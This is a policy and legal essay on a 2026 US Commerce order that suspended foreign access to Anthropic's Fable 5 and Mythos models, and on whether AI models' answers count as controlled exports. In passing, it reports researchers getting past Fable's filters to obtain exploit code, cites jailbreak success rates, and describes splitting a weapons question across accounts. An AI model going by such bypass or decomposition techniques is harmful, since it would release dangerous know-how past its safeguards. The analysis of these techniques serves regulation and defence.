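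Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter barred foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model without a licence. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone that night. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a note by Spencer Fane, a law firm that opposed the order in court, says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

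Applying for licences was not a realistic alternative. The letter required "an individually-validated license" (News Times 2026, carrying a Bloomberg report). For foreign employees, BIS normally accepts one person per application, and it processed about 30,500 applications of all kinds in 2025. Anthropic spoke of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. At one application per person, covering one in a thousand of 100 million users would have taken 100,000 applications, or more than three years of BIS's work at its 2025 rate.

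The government lifted the controls in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on June 26 Lutnick cited "significant progress" and dropped the licence requirement for Mythos at a list of approved organisations. Fable stayed blocked until he withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and it returned the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that he described the two weeks of talks as work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious failures, and computing power for government tests.

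### Two accounts of the failed safeguard

Both sides agree that the order followed a report from another company, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) identifies as Amazon. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's filters. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, called this "operability of a cyber weapon". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out Sacks's account, in which officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, the company refused, and the order was a reluctant last resort. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* gives a further reason from an administration official, who said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government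 had strengthened its own national security systems.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It tested eight other models, including some of its own older and weaker ones, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. One was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company. More than 80 security executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter that weekend, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

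Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the result was specific, and Amazon and the government had the material to check it. Officials have published no evaluation of their own. If the result is right, the reported failure gave foreigners nothing they did not already have, and a control aimed at it would fail the Corson panel's fourth criterion, which requires that the United States and careful allies be the only source. But Anthropic's comparison covers only one technique, so it does not resolve the official's further worry. The company itself expects that someone will eventually find a bypass that unlocks far more.

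Anthropic made a modest repair, training a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic says that a testing centre within the Commerce Department examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the centre disagreed with another part of the department, which had treated the old safeguards as inadequate.

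### A rule for one company

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a notice from BIS telling one company that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, and BIS does not have to publish a proposal or invite comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before it issued a public rule. A private letter makes sense in those cases because a published proposal would give the customer months to stock up.

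The letter cited section 744.22 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that someone will divert an item to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. It also cited section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security.

Critics say a regulation about spies in named countries is a poor match for a ban on every foreigner. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice of section odd and notes that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent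 for a worldwide requirement on that basis.

Commerce could reply that the section concerns diversion. A Chinese intelligence officer can open an account by posing as a Canadian, so a ban limited to Chinese users would not stop him. But he can also pose as an American, and the order left Americans free to use both models. The risk of diversion may justify verifying customers' identities, but it does not explain why the order treated Americans differently from everyone else.

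The second authority raises a procedural problem. On June 18, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the statute's interagency review and public notice process before treating the models as an emerging technology. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they also asked whether officials had tested competing models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters did not require one. That may be true of the letters in general, but it does not settle what the statute requires before Commerce can call something an emerging technology.

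Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to show the government their most advanced models before release. The order made this voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". On June 26, the day Lutnick partly released Mythos, OpenAI released its own new model to a short list of partners the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Companies find it harder to decline a voluntary request when officials have just shown that they can shut down a competitor's product overnight.

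### The weights and the running model

Export law fits a model's weights fairly well. Anyone with the weights, the software to run them and enough computing power can operate a private copy, so sending the weights to Munich is much like sending a factory's complete production file. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls weights the cleanest fit for the existing rules. But customers never receive Fable's weights, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company might need some of them to repair the safeguards.

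Even for those employees, the law is unclear, because the deemed export rule excludes object code. Model weights are a long list of numbers that no one can read as instructions. Showing them to a German researcher in San Francisco is a deemed export if they count as technology, but may not be if they count as software, because they look more like object code than source code.

The case for controlling use of a running model is much weaker. Under the EAR, a release has to reveal technology, and potential access is not enough. A Fable user sees neither the weights nor the source code, and she can't work out the model's design from its replies.

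For years, BIS had also treated remote use of software as a service rather than an export. It said so in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's note, summarises the position. A company exported nothing when it hosted commercial software on an American server and let foreigners use it there, provided they could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Ordinary use of Fable meets the conditions about code. Whether an answer can itself be controlled technology is a separate question, and the letter restricted the models rather than particular answers.

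Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could also rely on the exemption for published software. This looks doubtful, because Anthropic does not let anyone copy Fable, and selling the public a service does not publish the program behind it.

### What the government could reply

Commerce's best technical argument concerns distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The second model has different weights but can acquire many of the same abilities. Anthropic has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extract its models' abilities this way, so the company would find it awkward to dismiss the danger.

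Harvard Law Review argues that the possibility of extraction does not turn access into a release, because the deemed export rule leaves out object code even though a skilled programmer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The comparison works for a foreign user in California but less well for one in Munich, because the object code exemption does not apply to shipments abroad. A better answer is that distillation takes a very large number of questions, and someone who asks Fable to check a contract has copied nothing. The danger of distillation would justify limits on volume, or a ban on customers caught doing it, but hardly a licence requirement before anyone's first question.

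The government could also argue from the purpose of the law. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that "access to capability" crosses the border while the technology stays in the United States. A foreign army that can question a model all day has much of what it would gain from owning a copy, without having to buy the computers. The Bucy report ranked this kind of repeated questioning among the most effective ways to transfer know-how. Officials could add that BIS wrote its opinions about programs that stored files or did calculations, none of which could teach a customer anything. Both points are good reasons to change the law, but they are weaker as readings of the present regulation, which depends on what technology the user has received.

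Other legal powers could restrict access to a model without treating that access as an export. Commerce can restrict what Americans do for foreign military and intelligence bodies, which could cover services as well as shipments, but only for those customers. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services, but the emergency statute behind them bars controls on "informational materials", and an AI company would surely claim that its model's answers qualify. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could place models above some technical threshold in a temporary category of the Commerce Control List. This would at least treat all companies alike, but classifying the model as a controlled item would not establish that a person who uses it from abroad has received an export.

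### Weights, remote access and rented chips

Three other measures, one of which has not become law, show how differently officials and Congress have approached the problem.

| Measure | What it controls | Status | Does it cover a foreigner's question to a model on an American server? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights rule, January 2025 | Exports of the weights of the largest closed models | Unenforced from May 2025, removed in November 2026 | No |
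| Order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Any use of two models by foreign nationals | Withdrawn after 18 days | Yes |
| Remote Access Security Act | Remote use of controlled items by foreign persons | Passed the House in January 2026, then went to a Senate committee | It could, if Commerce found a serious risk |
| Remote computing rule, November 2026 | Exports of advanced chips to data centres with certain customers | In force | No |

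The Biden administration's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by BIS, created the first control on weights. It left out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the law firm King & Spalding. BIS listed the weights as technology, which avoided the doubt about object code. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, because the rule would have "stifled American innovation". Thirteen months later it imposed a stricter control on two models by letter.

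The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in Congress, would amend the 2018 Act to cover remote access as well as exports. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, from a different location than the item, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that such use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. A German in California who queries a server in Virginia would fit that definition, so the bill would also cover foreigners inside the United States. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned rules but would not need their approval.

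The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* listed it as still in the Senate Banking Committee in August 2026. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that Commerce lacks this power now. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes a law to remove doubt, and one chamber's vote does not change what the 2018 Act means. Two other House members introduced a narrower bill on the day Mythos partly returned. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes it as a response to Chinese companies renting computing power they cannot buy. These lawmakers still saw remote use of chips as a gap in the law two weeks after Commerce had claimed authority over remote use of a model.

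BIS moved to close part of that gap in November. Its new rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to certain companies. It covers companies that are based, or whose parent is based, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a score that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

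The rule does not treat a conversation with an AI model as an export. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes its subject as chips and servers, particularly in third countries. The licence applies to a physical chip that goes abroad or changes hands there, and remote access matters only as a use of that chip. A chip that stays in Virginia seems to fall outside the rule, no matter who rents it. BIS was therefore able to restrict remote computing without deciding whether remote access is itself an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old position on cloud services but does not entirely overturn it.

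Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that BIS made contestable assertions about the legal status of earlier remote arrangements, so the agency may still argue that it had more power even before the rule. Five months after Commerce had judged two models too dangerous for any foreigner to use, the same rule deleted the entry for model weights from the Commerce Control List, which was the only entry written for such models. Commerce can still restrict unlisted items based on who receives them and for what purpose.

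### The lawsuit that ended too early

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, sued over the order, though Anthropic did not. The company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Fable. Its developers included Canadians working in Canada. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's description of the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

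Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the 2018 Act, and also invoked the emergency statute's protection for informational materials. The first argument was more promising. Congress has withdrawn the usual statutory review of BIS's decisions, but courts can still hear a claim that an agency acted outside its authority, as a Lawfare article on chip export fees points out. Such a claim would have let a judge decide whether access to a model is an export. A complaint that the order was unreasonable would have had much less chance. Even a claim about authority can fail when national security is involved, as FedEx's defeat under the same Act shows.

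The facts favored Legion, whose developers lived in a country closely allied with the United States, had no evident connection to any intelligence service, and used the model to write legal software. But Anthropic restored access a week after the complaint, and Legion dropped the case. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that companies building on American AI still face "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". She was speaking for a client, but no ruling prevents another letter. An order that lasts only a few weeks could also escape court review, because a lawsuit usually takes longer.

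### Sorting users by nationality

The deemed export rule was designed for workplaces. The engineer's firm knows who its employees are, has seen their work papers, and can ask her German colleague about his citizenship before she shows him a drawing. An AI company may know only a user's email address and payment card. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that users register without stating their nationality, that they can disguise their location with cheap software, and that nothing in the order stopped an American from forwarding answers to a foreigner.

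Anthropic could not check hundreds of millions of people in 90 minutes, but with months to prepare it could demand passports, as banks do, so R Street goes too far in calling compliance "completely impossible". Anthropic would have to collect passports from Americans as well, because it could not tell citizens from visitors without documents. Mythos had so few users that the company could perhaps have sorted them by hand within days. Reddie notes that shutting off everyone may also have served a political purpose, since it made the burden of the order visible to American customers.

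Those customers lost access because of a rule that did not apply to them. This also made the order more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. If a company can obey a ban on foreigners only by cutting off everyone, a judge might consider the ban's practical effect as well as its wording.

Commerce dropped the nationality test before it lifted the order. The June 26 letter let approved organisations and "their foreign national employees" use Mythos, and it restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. Commerce now relied on its judgement of the employer, which is closer to what the Deemed Export Advisory Committee proposed in 2007. For the next four days, a foreign engineer at an approved company could use Mythos, the more dangerous of the two models, while an American lawyer at home could not use the safer one.

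## Whether an AI system's answers are controlled today

Lutnick's letter restricted two models regardless of what users asked them. Export law might also apply to a single answer from any model. Suppose a camera designer in Munich asks an American company's AI model how to make a thermal camera that takes thirty pictures a second, and the model gives the gases, temperatures and times for thinning the sensor's plates. An American engineer who emailed the designer the same unpublished settings would need any licence the Commerce list requires for Germany. No official has announced whether the AI company would need one too.

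The main weakness of the June order is that the designer never sees the model's weights. Treating each answer as technology avoids this problem, because he does receive the answer. The Harvard Law Review credits this idea to Rozenshtein but doubts that it would have saved the order, because officials would have been restricting answers that did not exist yet.

### A definition without an author

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law clearly covers an AI system's answers. The ITAR define technical data by what the information is required for, and the EAR define technology by what the information is necessary for. Neither definition mentions who or what wrote the information. A missile schematic is equally useful to a foreign weapons programme whether it comes from a leaked file or an AI system.

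This is the natural reading, but it leaves room for doubt about whether wrong answers are controlled. Under the EAR, the list controls only technology that is peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance. If the model invents an etching time that ruins the plates, the designer has not received such technology, even if the answer looks plausible. Someone would have to test the model's settings to learn whether they work, whereas settings from a working factory come with good evidence that they do.

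The Law Reform Institute, whose leaders include former State Department lawyers, tested publicly available models from four leading American developers across several categories of the Munitions List. It worked with an expert who had analysed commodity jurisdiction questions for the State Department, and they judged whether the models' replies would probably count as ITAR technical data. Every model produced such information in at least one category.

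The institute calls the result a proof of concept. It did not benchmark the models comprehensively or manufacture anything to check whether the answers were right. It also keeps the categories secret to avoid showing readers how to get around the rules, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. The finding that the information was "likely" controlled is an expert judgement, not a State Department determination. The test is weaker evidence about the Commerce list, because the EAR have a clause about peculiar responsibility that the ITAR lack.

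However, the testers asked straightforward questions and did not try jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Just Security cites research in which professional testers bypassed safeguards more than 70 percent of the time. A determined user could probably have extracted more, and newer models are more capable.

### The company or the user

Export law places the duty to get a licence on the exporter. The EAR define the exporter as a person in the United States with authority to control the sending of an item abroad. The designer in Munich doesn't qualify, and he is the recipient anyway. Just Security concludes that the exporter is the company, at least when the same company develops and runs the model, because it decides who may use the model and which safeguards to install. (If an American user asks the question and emails the answer to Munich, she is an exporter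 in the ordinary way.)

Commerce once reached a different conclusion about a related business, cloud computing. In an advisory opinion, BIS (2009) reasoned that a company that rents out computing power is not the exporter of the data its customers produce with it, because the customer gets the main benefit of sending the results abroad. The exception is a provider that acts as the customer's agent. But a customer outside the United States cannot be the exporter either, so on this reasoning controlled technology could leave the country without anyone counting as its exporter. BIS added that the provider need not ask about its customers' nationality.

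An AI company's business differs from the one in that opinion. The 2009 customers supplied their own data, and the provider could not see what they were running, whereas an AI company receives the question in plain language and its own model composes the reply. The same opinion said that unpublished instructions or consulting from the provider, given to teach customers how to use the service, would fall under the EAR. A model's technical reply looks more like that consulting than like a customer's own results. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which also concerned the remote use of software, acknowledged that "there may be export of technology in this context". So the opinions protect access to a model much better than they protect its answers, and the company is the most likely exporter.

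Just Security adds that a company could still be civilly liable when a user jailbreaks its model, since a civil fine requires no fault. BIS blames the thief when someone uses a stolen password to download drawings, and the company could argue that a jailbreak is similar. That defence would not apply if the user got the information by asking for it without a jailbreak.

Steptoe's *Artificial Intelligence and the Landscape of US National Security Law* (2024) suggests that the EAR might not cover a model's answers if the model runs on foreign servers and was trained without controlled American data. If the training data include American technology, the usual test compares the value of the American part with the value of the whole. Nobody has a good way to apply this test to a single answer, because it is often unclear which data produced it.

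### A private reply from a public model

Many answers need no licence because they repeat what a journal or public website has already published. If nobody has published the plate settings but anyone may use the model, the company could argue that the settings are public because anyone can get them by asking.

Just Security rejects this argument because a reply goes to one person, while both sets of rules require the information to be available to the public at large. That seems right. Unlike a library book, an answer doesn't exist until somebody asks for it, and the system may have different settings for the next person who asks.

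Oddly, the company would have a good claim to the EAR's exemption if it posted every answer on an open website, but a private answer to one designer in Munich would have a weaker one. Under the ITAR, posting an answer would probably not exempt it, so a model can give an ITAR-controlled answer just by repeating something from a website.

### Public facts in a new combination

Suppose the designer's plates are 500 nanometres thick and, by the textbook formula, must be thinned to 250 to keep up at thirty pictures a second (these figures are invented). A published paper reports that a certain gas removes 5 nanometres a second. The model divides 250 by 5 and tells him to etch for 50 seconds. No publication contains that instruction, although every fact used to derive it is public.

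According to Just Security, a model can create new controlled information by combining public sources or extrapolating from them. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) agree in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, but Khawam and Schnabel both work at the Law Reform Institute, so this is not independent support. Steptoe considers the question open, and thinks that controlling a new presentation of public data would go well beyond BIS's existing guidance and be hard to administer. The Energy Department has an explicit rule on compilations of nuclear information, but BIS would have to derive a similar rule from the EAR's general wording.

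A sensible test would be how much the model added. Published facts are still published when a model collects ten of them on one page. If the model infers a process step that specialists had missed, it has produced new information in any ordinary sense. The fifty-second instruction adds little, since any competent engineer could do the division, and requiring a licence for it would come close to requiring one for arithmetic. But in a real factory, thinning a plate also changes how well it absorbs infrared light and whether it bends, and a model that solved all of those problems together would have added a great deal.

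Steptoe wrote in 2024 that many models merely combined existing public data, and expected the question of whether their answers are controlled to become more pressing once models could generate new ideas. Models can now do so, and in July 2026 Anthropic's researchers used one to find cipher attacks that were new to cryptographers.

### Tailored help with a weapon

The ITAR control help with weapons separately from information, so an answer made entirely of public facts may still need authorisation if it is a defense service. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that an American who uses an AI system as a tool to help a foreign person develop a better weapon already needs authorisation, even if nothing about the AI is controlled.

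The law is less clear when no human consultant is involved. Suppose the designer in Munich is working on a military rifle sight. He describes his smeared pictures, the model identifies the relevant physics and suggests a change, and he tries it and returns with the results. The model is doing what the consultant did for the company in Turin.

The definition still requires someone to have furnished the assistance, and the company is the only candidate in the United States. Whether it counts as furnishing assistance probably depends on what it knows. A company that signs a contract with a foreign missile maker, or keeps serving an account after its own monitoring has revealed a weapons project, would struggle to deny that it is helping. A company that sells subscriptions to strangers is closer to a textbook author, although its AI system, unlike a textbook, can answer follow-up questions. The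 State Department has not explained how the definition applies to either case.

### What a laboratory's own staff receive

An AI laboratory knows its employees' nationalities, so it cannot claim that it didn't. Its internal models may also be more capable than its public ones and lack their safeguards. If answers can be exports, a Canadian researcher in San Francisco who obtains unpublished controlled technology from such a model has received a deemed export.

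In 2011 BIS told cloud providers that they needed no deemed export licences for foreign IT staff who could see customers' controlled data, because the provider did not count as the exporter of that data (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). This guidance might help a technician who maintains the servers, but not a researcher whose job is to find out what dangerous information the model contains.

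AI laboratories employ foreign researchers to test models before release, and Bloomfield and colleagues argue that export rules obstruct these researchers' work on biological weapons. Many of the leading experts are Canadian, British or European. Getting authorisation can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish their evaluations in weeks. The EAR allow certain biological technology to be shared without a licence with members of the Australia Group, whose 43 participants coordinate controls on chemical and biological weapons. The ITAR have exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia, but these exclude controlled information on biological agents. For that information, a laboratory must either keep its foreign experts away from it or apply to the State Department, which can approve repeated disclosures to named people over several years.

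In October 2025, OpenAI complained to the White House about "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing", including export controls. It asked for general authorisations covering tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI has an interest in fewer rules, but its request was narrow, and preventing a British biologist from finding a dangerous flaw does little for American security.

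In the meantime, a laboratory can adapt the technology control plans that universities and defence firms use. Just Security suggests logging all internal conversations with models, screening staff and limiting who can use which system. Such a plan reduces the risk of a violation but does not replace a licence where the law requires one.

### Classifying an answer in seconds

To decide whether the designer may have his answer, the company has to find out within a few seconds what the answer contains, who is asking, and what others have already published.

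Judging the content can take an expert hours. For the camera, the expert has to know which process steps take a sensor past the controlled frame rate. The user's nationality and location also matter, because the same answer may need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, may be a deemed export to a South African in Ohio, and may be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. Users can lie about both. Checking the published literature may be the hardest part, because the company would have to search everything, in every language, to show that a setting is not public, although one paper is enough to show that it is.

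AI might help with some of this. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, describes a small test in which researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to find the right Commerce list entries for various products. It recognised an Nvidia circuit board from a picture alone and identified a controlled chipmaking machine from its name. IAPS found the results promising, but the model sometimes relied on hints in the descriptions. IAPS also says that no errors are acceptable, and that checking a classification takes a person as much effort as making one, so using AI with human review would save no labour. Alotaibi, Lisitsa and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Export Control Screening*, tested two older models on descriptions of British research projects. They concluded that the models could support early screening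 but still needed human oversight.

Both studies dealt with descriptions that a specialist could take time to examine. A filter on a public model must handle a huge number of questions, nearly all of them harmless. Suppose a model receives a billion questions a day, and 1 in 100,000 is a request for controlled information. Suppose also that a filter catches 99 percent of those requests and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of the other questions.

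| Type of question | Asked per day | Blocked | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks controlled information | 10,000 | 9,900 | 100 |
| Everything else | 999,990,000 | 999,990 | 998,990,010 |

The filter wrongly blocks about a million questions for the 9,900 it correctly blocks, so fewer than 1 in 100 blocked users were asking for controlled information. Most of the users blocked by mistake would be engineers, scientists and students, because their questions are the most similar to those the filter is meant to stop. If a specialist spent an hour reviewing each blocked question, the company would need about 126,000 specialists working eight hours a day.

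A second filter would help. Suppose a slower, more careful model rechecks everything the first filter blocked, clearing 99 percent of the harmless questions and keeping the block on 99 percent of the others. Wrong blocks would drop to about 10,000 a day and correct ones to about 9,800. This works only if the two models make different mistakes, and they may well misjudge the same questions.

The hundred answers that get through each day are a legal problem too. If each one were a violation of the EAR, the fixed maximum fine of $374,474 per violation would add up to about $37 million a day. BIS probably would not seek that much, but a company that catches 99 percent of controlled requests still could not honestly say it complies.

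### What agencies and companies do now

In 2024, Steptoe found no clear guidance from BIS on when a model's answers fall under the EAR. Just Security later reported that neither BIS nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance on such answers. The summary of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on rented computing power, does not mention them. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says many states are also unsure how export controls apply to AI algorithms, training data and models, and it wants them to publish their interpretations.

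Companies have usage rules that generally forbid help with weapons, and they train models to refuse dangerous requests. Steptoe lists further measures, including removing controlled material from the training data, erasing particular concepts from a model, filtering its replies and monitoring users' prompts. Cleaning the training data is not enough, because a model may work out controlled information from harmless sources.

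Most of these safeguards target obvious danger, which is a poor match for what the control lists cover. The designer asks about thinning a plate without mentioning a weapon, and the question looks like ordinary manufacturing, so a weapons filter would probably let it through. The same filter might block a history student's question about how the first atomic bombs worked, although she could find the answer in any good library.

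### Narrower duties

Just Security recommends that the government concentrate on the most sensitive subjects and stop expecting companies to catch everything. Developers would face strict expectations for a few technologies and looser ones for most dual-use items. This would bring the law closer to what filters can do. A filter for a small set of subjects can use detailed tests written by specialists, as Anthropic's nuclear classifier does, and its mistaken blocks affect fewer people.

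Bloomfield and colleagues propose a safe harbour for safety testing, which would protect a company from liability if it met set conditions. Approved organisations could share test results with screened experts from low-risk countries without a licence for each case, but they would have to keep records for the government and submit to audits. The proposal is sensible because it covers a small number of known people doing a defined job, but it does not address how a company should deal with millions of strangers.

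Catch-all controls, which depend on how someone will use an item rather than whether it is listed, are already in force. The EAR forbid Americans to support foreign nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons without a licence, even if all the information involved is public. In 2009, BIS told cloud providers that renting out computing power was not itself an export, but that the missile, chemical and biological restrictions still applied to their services. For an AI company, these rules avoid most of the difficulties about exporters, publication and new combinations of facts. CSET argues that they also raise no prior restraint problem because they govern activities rather than information. This claim is too confident, because Chief Justice Roberts rejected a similar argument about expert advice before upholding the terrorism statute on other grounds.

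The rules depend on what the company knows. A company counts as knowing something if it is aware that it is highly probable, or if it deliberately avoids learning the facts. So an AI company cannot protect itself by refusing to read conversations that its filter has flagged. But it will usually not know when a careful user breaks a missile problem into twenty innocent questions. These weapons rules also would not cover the thermal camera.

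Foreign models may answer questions that American models refuse. Just Security warns that broad restrictions would weaken American companies while the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek and Moonshot operate without comparable limits. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make control harder still. If the designer runs one on his own computer in Munich, no company sends him the answer or can filter it. An American developer that releases its weights to everyone may therefore have fewer export duties than one that keeps them private and tries to block dangerous answers.

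This is a strong objection to filtering for everything on the control lists, but it is stronger for some subjects than others. Officials could put the same questions to American, foreign and downloadable models and have specialists compare the answers, much as Anthropic did with the software flaws that led to the June order. An American filter inconveniences American users and protects almost nothing if a foreign model already gives a working answer. If the foreign answer is vague or wrong, the filter delays access to a good one until foreign models catch up, and for biological weapons even a short delay may justify wrongly blocking many questions. Officials would have to decide how much of the comparison to publish, because a foreign weapons programme could use a list of the subjects on which only American models give good answers to decide what to ask them.

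## What changes when the advisor knows more than its regulators

Deciding what to filter by comparing American and foreign answers requires specialists who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Such specialists usually exist, although the cipher attacks of July 2026 were new even to cryptographers. A superhuman AI advisor would go much further, knowing more than any human expert in most technical fields. Its users, such as power companies and hospitals, would want help with civilian work. Its keepers (the company that runs it and the government that supervises the company) would want to give that help without giving a rival state a military advantage. No agency has written rules for such an advisor, so this section analyzes how existing rules would work, except where it credits an argument to a source.

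### The premises that fail

Control lists describe things that somebody has already built, or at least imagined. If the advisor finds a new way to make a listed jet engine, the controls apply at once, because they cover the methods required to make a listed item, even new ones. But if it invents a device that no list describes, the instructions for making it usually need no licence. Officials have two fallbacks, though both require somebody to notice first what the device could do. Category XXI of the Munitions List lets the State Department control military items that no other category covers. Catch-all controls apply to unlisted technology, but, as SIPRI explains, only for certain uses, such as weapons of mass destruction.

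Lists also change slowly. In 2019 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates its members' control lists, agreed on revisions, the last of which reached the American list in March 2021 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021). Congress requires a review of the Munitions List at least every three years, but the Commerce list has no required schedule, according to Embree and Fein (2026) in *Four Defense Export Reforms for the United States*, a Heritage Foundation paper. They complain that the lists restrict technologies long after the world market offers them. With an advisor, technologies would emerge and lose their importance faster than officials could add them to the lists or remove them.

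A reviewer also has to recognise what is sensitive. The NSA could do this for cryptography papers in 1982, but nobody would understand the advisor's answers as well. Reviewers could ask the advisor, or a second AI system, whether an answer has a military use. Engineers could probably check any use the reply described, but they would have to consider every possible weapon to confirm a reply that there was none. Reviewers who accepted that reply would be trusting an AI system on the question they are supposed to supervise.

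Speed is the most obvious mismatch. From October 2013 to the end of 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 625 licence applications a month, or about 20 a day, for a group of military aircraft and gas turbine items, according to the bureau's *The First USML to CCL Regulatory Change*. If the advisor received a billion questions a day and one in a million concerned the same items, reviewers would face 1,000 a day. BIS approved 91 percent of the licence applications, so the delay would fall mostly on answers that officials had no objection to. Mark and Scher expect a similar mismatch in rulemaking, between bureaucratic timelines and AI progress.

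Users can also ask for controlled knowledge in parts, from separate accounts. They might ask from one account how air flows through a ribbed channel, from a second which coatings resist heat, and from a third how to stop a ceramic core from shifting inside a mould. None of these questions mentions a jet engine, but a competent team could use the answers together to make a turbine blade. The Energy Department's rule on compilations addresses this problem for nuclear information, but it works only if somebody sees the whole collection.

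The premise that know-how spreads mainly through long personal contact also weakens, though it still partly holds. The Corson panel worried most about long-term visitors to laboratories because, in the words of the National Academies report, know-how is "rarely communicated effectively in written form or in brief conversations". An advisor that can examine a photograph of a cracked casting, suggest the next trial and do the same again the next day is much closer to a mentor than to a manual, although some skills would still have to come from practice at the furnace.

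### The Corson criteria applied to an advisor

The panel wrote its four criteria to identify the few areas of university research that might need restrictions. The table applies them to the advisor's answers.

| Criterion | University research in 1982 | The advisor's answers |
|---|---|---|
| The field moves fast, and science soon becomes products | Part of microelectronics, and little else | Any field in which the advisor can design the product as well as explain the science |
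| Direct military use, or dual use involving production techniques | Some engineering | Many answers that tell a manufacturer how to make something |
| A significant near-term military advantage for the rival | Few results, partly because Soviet weapon designers were conservative | More results, because the advisor could also help the rival apply them |
| No source except the United States and equally careful friends | Uncommon | Every new answer, until another state has a comparable advisor |

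The panel thought the science of aerodynamic design should stay free of controls, despite its obvious military importance, because the field was mature and moved slowly. An advisor could make it move quickly again. The panel also exempted research on monoclonal antibodies, proteins that bind to a chosen target, because it saw no way for this work to produce a significant military advance. An advisor might see a way that the panel's members could not.

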